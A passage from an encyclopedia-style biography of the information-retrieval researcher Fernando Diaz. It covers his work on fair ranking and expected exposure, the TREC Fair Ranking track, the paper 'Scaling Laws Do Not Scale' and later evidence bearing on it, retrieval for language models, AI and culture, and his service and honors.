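Training directly for expected exposure improved on the standard goals by only 3.9%, but for groups it improved on the better of the two standard goals by 59%. The "demographic" groups were three ranges of PageRank, a score based on links between web pages, rather than actual demographic data.

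### Criticism and extensions

Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how randomized results affect users' satisfaction, particularly over time. They also point out that the ideal gives more exposure to documents with higher relevance grades. If documents by an underrepresented group tend to receive lower grades, a system can follow the principle perfectly and still give the group little attention. They suggest that a different target may be needed in that case.

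In a broader criticism, *Fair ranking* (2022), Patro, Porcaro and colleagues question how closely exposure tracks what people gain from a ranking. A high position does not always bring a sale or a job, and its effects can spread to others or build up over time. In music, for example, Mehrotra and Carterette report that when an artist releases a new track, related artists benefit too. Counting only each artist's own exposure would miss this effect.

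In the 2020 paper, Diaz and colleagues leave repeated decisions and the cumulative effects of randomization to future work. Their method can use more realistic models of how people browse, which would improve the estimate of attention but still not measure income or opportunity.

Diaz and Mitra returned to the measure in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022), written with Haolun Wu, Chen Ma and Xue Liu. They wanted to detect patterns across many users. For example, a site might list two equally relevant jobs, one of them better paid. One version of the site picks an order at random for each user and keeps it. Another always puts the better-paid job first for men and second for women. Each user sees one job with an exposure of 1 and the other with 0.5, so the 2020 measure gives both versions the same error. If exposure is first averaged among men and among women separately,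 the two jobs come out roughly equal within each group in the first version but not in the second. The paper defines a family of such measures for groups of users as well as groups of items.

### The TREC track and the survey

Diaz, Biega, Ekstrand and Sebastian Kohlmeier organized a Fair Ranking track at TREC in 2019 and 2020, and Sergey Feldman joined them in the second year. The task was to rank documents so that their authors got fair exposure.

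The 2020 track put expected exposure into practice. In earlier TREC tracks, teams submitted one ranking per query. Now they had to submit several, as if many people had typed the same query, and the organizers averaged each author's exposure over them. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) gives the exposure of author a in one ranking as

e_a = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) ∏_{j<i} (1 − p_j)

where the sum runs over the positions i of the author's documents, counting from 1, and p_j is the probability that a reader stops after examining the document at position j. This model takes account of what comes before a document. Suppose γ is 0.5, and readers stop half the time after a relevant document and never after an irrelevant one. An author in third place has an exposure of 0.25 if the two documents above are irrelevant, but only 0.0625 if both are relevant, because many readers will already have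 found what they wanted.

Measuring fairness to groups of authors requires knowing who belongs to which group, and that information is often missing. In 2021 Diaz, Biega, Ekstrand and others published a method for estimating fairness from incomplete group labels.

Ekstrand, Robin Burke and Diaz also taught tutorials on fairness at two 2019 conferences, SIGIR and the ACM conference on recommender systems. In 2022, with Anubrata Das, they published a book-length survey of the field. It covers the basics of search and fairness research, then sorts fairness problems by the kind of harm and who suffers it.

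## Carnegie Mellon since 2023, professional service and honors

Diaz joined Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute (LTI) in 2023 as an associate professor with tenure. His March 2026 CV gives September as the start of the job and August as the start of his university affiliation. He is still a staff research scientist at Google as well, and his homepage lists both posts. He had moved from Google's Montreal office to Pittsburgh in April 2023.

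In the January version of his CV, Diaz divides his research at the LTI into three themes: quantitative evaluation of AI systems, AI systems that use retrieval, and the cultural impact of AI in fields such as music and literature.

### Students and teaching

Diaz names five current students in his CV: Shaily Bhatt, Athiya Deviyani, Alfredo Gomez, Jessica Huynh and To Eun Kim. He doesn't give their degree programs, but he writes that he trains doctoral students for jobs in universities and industry. He advises Gomez with Mona Diab and Huynh with Jeffrey Bigham. Mila also lists a doctoral student at McGill.

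In 2024 he taught a new graduate course, Quantitative Evaluation of Language Technologies, and prepared all its lectures and homework. He calls it the first graduate course on the subject but does not say whether he means at Carnegie Mellon or anywhere.

The course covers measurement and experiments in offline and online evaluation. Offline evaluation uses existing labels, such as TREC's relevance judgments. In online evaluation, researchers observe real users, as Diaz did with clicks on news at Yahoo. Online results are usually closer to what a developer wants to know, but a bad system can annoy or harm people during the experiment.

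### "Scaling Laws Do Not Scale"

Diaz's broadest criticism of AI evaluation is *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023), which he wrote with Michael Madaio, a colleague at Google Research. In it, they dispute a common reason for training AI models on ever larger datasets. The final version (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

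A scaling law is a formula, often a power law, for how a model's performance improves with more training data, more computing power or a larger model. If error is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data, doubling the data reduces the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Diaz and Madaio call the improvement "superlinear", which is wrong for a law like this one because each additional document helps less than the one before. Their argument doesn't depend on the improvement being superlinear.

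They start from the difference between a model's quality and the number that researchers use to measure it. They write the true quality of a model for a population 𝒰 as

μ*(𝒰, π(D))

where π(D) is the model trained on dataset D. Nobody can observe this directly. Researchers instead calculate

μ(U, π(D))

where μ is a particular metric and U is a sample of data from the population. A scaling study finds that μ rises with the size of D. People then conclude that μ* rises too, and for everyone. For a system that answers questions, μ might be its accuracy at predicting the next word, while μ* depends on whether people understand the answers.

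The argument has four steps.

First, evaluation data always come from particular people. Diaz and Madaio cite a 2013 finding that less than 20% of the US population used Twitter, then a common source of data for research on society as a whole. Collections of web text may leave out communities that rely on radio or whose languages have little written material online.

Larger samples contain more groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of a population, a random sample of 100 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one member. For 1,000 people the chance is 63%, and for 10,000 it is almost 100%. Real datasets tend to start with the people who are easiest to reach, so new groups appear more slowly than they would in a random sample, but Diaz and Madaio argue that the number of groups still grows.

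Third, groups can disagree about what makes a system good. In an online experiment covering 233 countries and territories, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and their choices varied substantially between cultures. Annotators from different demographic groups disagree about what counts as hate speech. Researchers found that fairness in India depends on caste and religion in ways that measures based on US discrimination law do not capture.

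Finally, a single metric is more likely to conflict with what some groups want as the number of groups grows. Training a model hard for that metric can then make it worse for those groups. Diaz and Madaio compare this to the "curse of multilinguality", in which languages must share a model's limited capacity and performance tends to drop most for those with little training data.

An ordinary fairness audit applies one metric to every group and looks for differences, as Diaz and others did when they audited search engines in 2017. Diaz and Madaio go further and argue that the metric itself may be wrong for some groups. Suppose a developer rewards short answers, which group A likes, but group B wants explanations. The scores below are invented.

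| Training data | Developer's score, group A | Developer's score, group B | Group B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10× | 70 | 68 | 55 |
| 100× | 80 | 76 | 50 |

An audit using the developer's score would show that both groups benefit and that a small gap has opened between them. The model is getting worse for group B, but an audit would show this only if its score reflected what group B wants.

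### Does the evidence support it?

The claim that the number of groups grows with the data is more convincing for deployed systems than for laboratory benchmarks. Most scaling studies use a fixed test set while the training data grow, so the groups in the test set stay the same. Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that benchmarks have fixed samples, and they suggest that scaling studies should also consider the size of the evaluation data. A random sample also stops adding groups once it includes them all, but a product's user base can keep growing.

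Disagreement between groups also matters less if a model can adapt to its users. A chatbot can give one person a short answer and another a long one. The conflict is harder to avoid when a single decision applies to everyone, such as when a platform uses a model to decide which posts are hateful.

Much of the evidence that Diaz and Madaio cite for harm from scale concerns larger models rather than larger datasets. In studies from 2021, larger models produced more toxic language, gave less truthful answers and were worse at detecting bias. Their main example for data is a study by Abeba Birhane and others of models trained on LAION, a collection of web images and captions. Models trained on more of it were more likely to label Black people's faces as those of criminals. The study is serious evidence that more data can do harm, but it doesn't show that communities wanted different things from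 the model.

Diaz and Madaio propose a more direct test in which the affected communities choose the metrics, which are then plotted against scale. Their conclusion would be strongly undercut if these metrics kept rising for every community, and supported if one leveled off or fell while the standard metric rose. A widening gap between groups would not be enough to support it, because both groups could still be improving.

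*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this with a test of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, professional and licensing exams. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on place, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time. Some questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Others, including questions about law, religion and disputed history, have different correct answers in different countries. Still others concern local knowledge, such as folk practices, that is hard to find outside the community's own sources.

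The table compares the smallest and largest models in five families on questions in their original languages. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Models | Same answer everywhere | Answer varies by country | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 → 27 | 49.6 → 65.2 | 43.9 → 57.2 | 36.1 → 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 → 70 | 37.5 → 56.7 | 36.9 → 55.1 | 29.5 → 45.3 |
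| Qwen 3, 8 → 32 | 60.1 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 54.6 | 38.8 → 43.1 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 → 32 | 39.8 → 50.0 | 38.2 → 48.8 | 35.2 → 38.7 |
| Apertus, 8 → 70 | 39.7 → 41.4 | 36.8 → 39.5 | 32.5 → 32.2 |

The middle column is the most relevant to Diaz and Madaio's argument, because local institutions decide which answers are correct and those answers can conflict. Larger models did better in all five families. This is evidence against the idea that a model must sacrifice some communities to serve others with different standards. Local knowledge improved in four families, though usually by less than knowledge that is the same everywhere, and did not improve in Apertus.

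The strongest commercial models do much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77.7% on questions whose answers vary by country and 75.2% on local knowledge. It also did better in the original languages than in English translation. But these figures are averages across languages, so performance could have declined in some of them. They also compare models of different sizes rather than models trained on different amounts of data. Exams also measure knowledge more than values.

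Results from other studies are mixed. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examines models that classify images in which the background or a nearby object can be misleading. Larger training sets were associated with better performance in every subgroup. The link with model size was much less consistent. The rank correlation between model size and performance fell from 0.52 when the surroundings matched the right answer to 0.16 when all the cues were misleading. The result for data is evidence against a simple version of Diaz and Madaio's argument, but the subgroups are kinds of image rather than communities.

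In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion at detecting hateful and offensive language in Arabic, but worse at detecting racism and threats in Bengali. The two models came from different releases, so size was not the only difference. The Bengali test also looks unstable, because adding a prompt reduced the larger model's score for detecting threats from 30.7 to 0.

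In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models to track how gaps between subpopulations change with scale. They conclude that scaling "is not a universal equalizer". This supports a moderate version of the argument, that an average improvement can hide unequal benefits. The stronger claim, that models may stop improving for some communities by those communities' own standards, still needs the test that Diaz and Madaio proposed.

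Researchers have cited the paper mainly as a warning about averages. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) includes it among the criticisms of scaling laws, as does *Position* (2025), which calls for more work on smaller models. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), which studies how the mix of groups in training data affects performance, also cites it.

### Values and alignment

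Diaz and Madaio also discuss AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. Another is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behavior so developers can correct it. Diaz and Madaio point out that the people who did this work in two prominent projects were mostly in the United States, and may not have been representative even of that country.

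Recruiting more widely would not settle which values should prevail when groups disagree. Established ways to work through disagreements, such as town halls and design workshops, suit small groups, and it is unclear how they would work for a system with users all over the world. Diaz and Madaio consider a simple rule, which is to judge a model by how well it serves the worst-off group by that group's own standards, but they warn that some groups' values are toxic. They also note that vulnerable communities may not want data collected about them. They do not offer a solution, though they favor smaller, local systems and research in partnership with communities.

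"Rigor in AI" (2025), a related paper Diaz wrote with Alexandra Olteanu and eight others, argues that rigorous research requires not only correct methods but also, among other things, clear concepts, openness about the norms that shape the work and conclusions that the evidence supports.

### Retrieval for language models

In 2022, Diaz, his former Amherst colleague Donald Metzler and three others proposed that search research should serve machines as well as people. In an abstract on Google Research's site, they argue that retrieval could make machine learning systems more efficient and easier to interpret. A now familiar example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers using documents fetched by a search system.

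"Towards Fair RAG" (2025), by Kim and Diaz, examines how fair ranking affects retrieval-augmented generation. The problem follows from Diaz's earlier work on exposure. If four documents are equally relevant but the language model reads only the top two, a fixed ranking would always leave out the same two. Shuffling all four would give each a 50% chance of being read. As with ordinary rankings, including irrelevant documents in the shuffle could reduce accuracy.

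Diaz also returned to search for human users. With Rikiya Takehi and Tetsuya Sakai, he wrote "Diversification as Risk Minimization", which won the best paper award at the 2026 ACM conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM), according to his CV. Diversification means covering several things a person might want from the same query. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and a page that covers only the more popular meaning will fail everyone who wanted the other. Such a page can still score well on average, which is one reason to also consider the risk of a very bad result.

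Since 2023 Diaz has worked on a TREC track for "tip of the tongue" searches, in which people remember details of something, such as a film's plot, but not its name. His collaborators include Kim, Bhaskar Mitra and Jaime Arguello, his former intern at Yahoo. Such searches are hard to collect in large numbers, and in 2025 the group published a method for eliciting queries to use in simulated tests. According to a post on Diaz's Bluesky feed, the organizers planned to use the method in that year's track.

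### AI, music and culture

Diaz's main collaborator on music and culture is Georgina Born, an anthropologist of music at University College London. Born, Diaz, Andres Ferraro and Gustavo Ferreira proposed a measure called commonality in 2022. It measures how much a recommender system familiarizes a whole population with chosen kinds of cultural work, whereas most measures assess how well the system suits each user. They tested more than 20 recommendation algorithms on films and found that commonality captured something that existing measures of usefulness, diversity and fairness did not. Born and Diaz also wrote an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content", on the cultural significance of music recommender systems. In January 2025 they held a seminar on culturally inclusive generative AI with Asia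 Biega, Mary Gray and Rida Qadri at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings. Diaz describes it in a Bluesky post as part of a series of workshops that began at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022.

He has pursued similar questions with Bhatt, one of his students at Carnegie Mellon. In a study with Supriti Vijay and Jeremiah Milbauer, they examined stories that five language models wrote on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They wanted to know whether the models reflected a culture in a story's plot and values or only inserted local names and places into a generic story. They identified and removed the words that distinguished one nationality's stories from another's, then compared what was left.

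Only 9–17% of the vocabulary accounted for the differences between nationalities. The remaining text contained repeated sequences of words, which suggests the models were filling in a common template. For 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the distinguishing words were offensive on average. A simple count of local references would miss both problems and might give a higher score to a model that added more stereotypes.

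### Service and honors

Diaz won the British Computer Society's Karen Spärck Jones Award in 2017. The award recognizes researchers in information retrieval and language processing who are fairly early in their careers. It is named for the British computer scientist who showed that a search system should give more weight to rare words than to common ones. In 2024 he joined the SIGIR Academy, which honors career-long contributions to information retrieval. His CV is the only source for his SIGIR Academy membership.

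He has also helped run several of the field's main conferences. He was general co-chair of WSDM in 2014 and SIGIR in 2021, though Google Research gives the year of his WSDM conference as 2013. In 2019 he oversaw paper selection as program co-chair of FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency now called FAccT. He lists himself as a member of its steering committee since 2018.

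Diaz was also awards chair of SIGIR from 2014 to 2016. He helped organize the 2018 and 2024 meetings in Lorne, Australia, where researchers discussed the future of information retrieval. Since 2022 he has served on the Association for Computing Machinery's committee on ethics and plagiarism.
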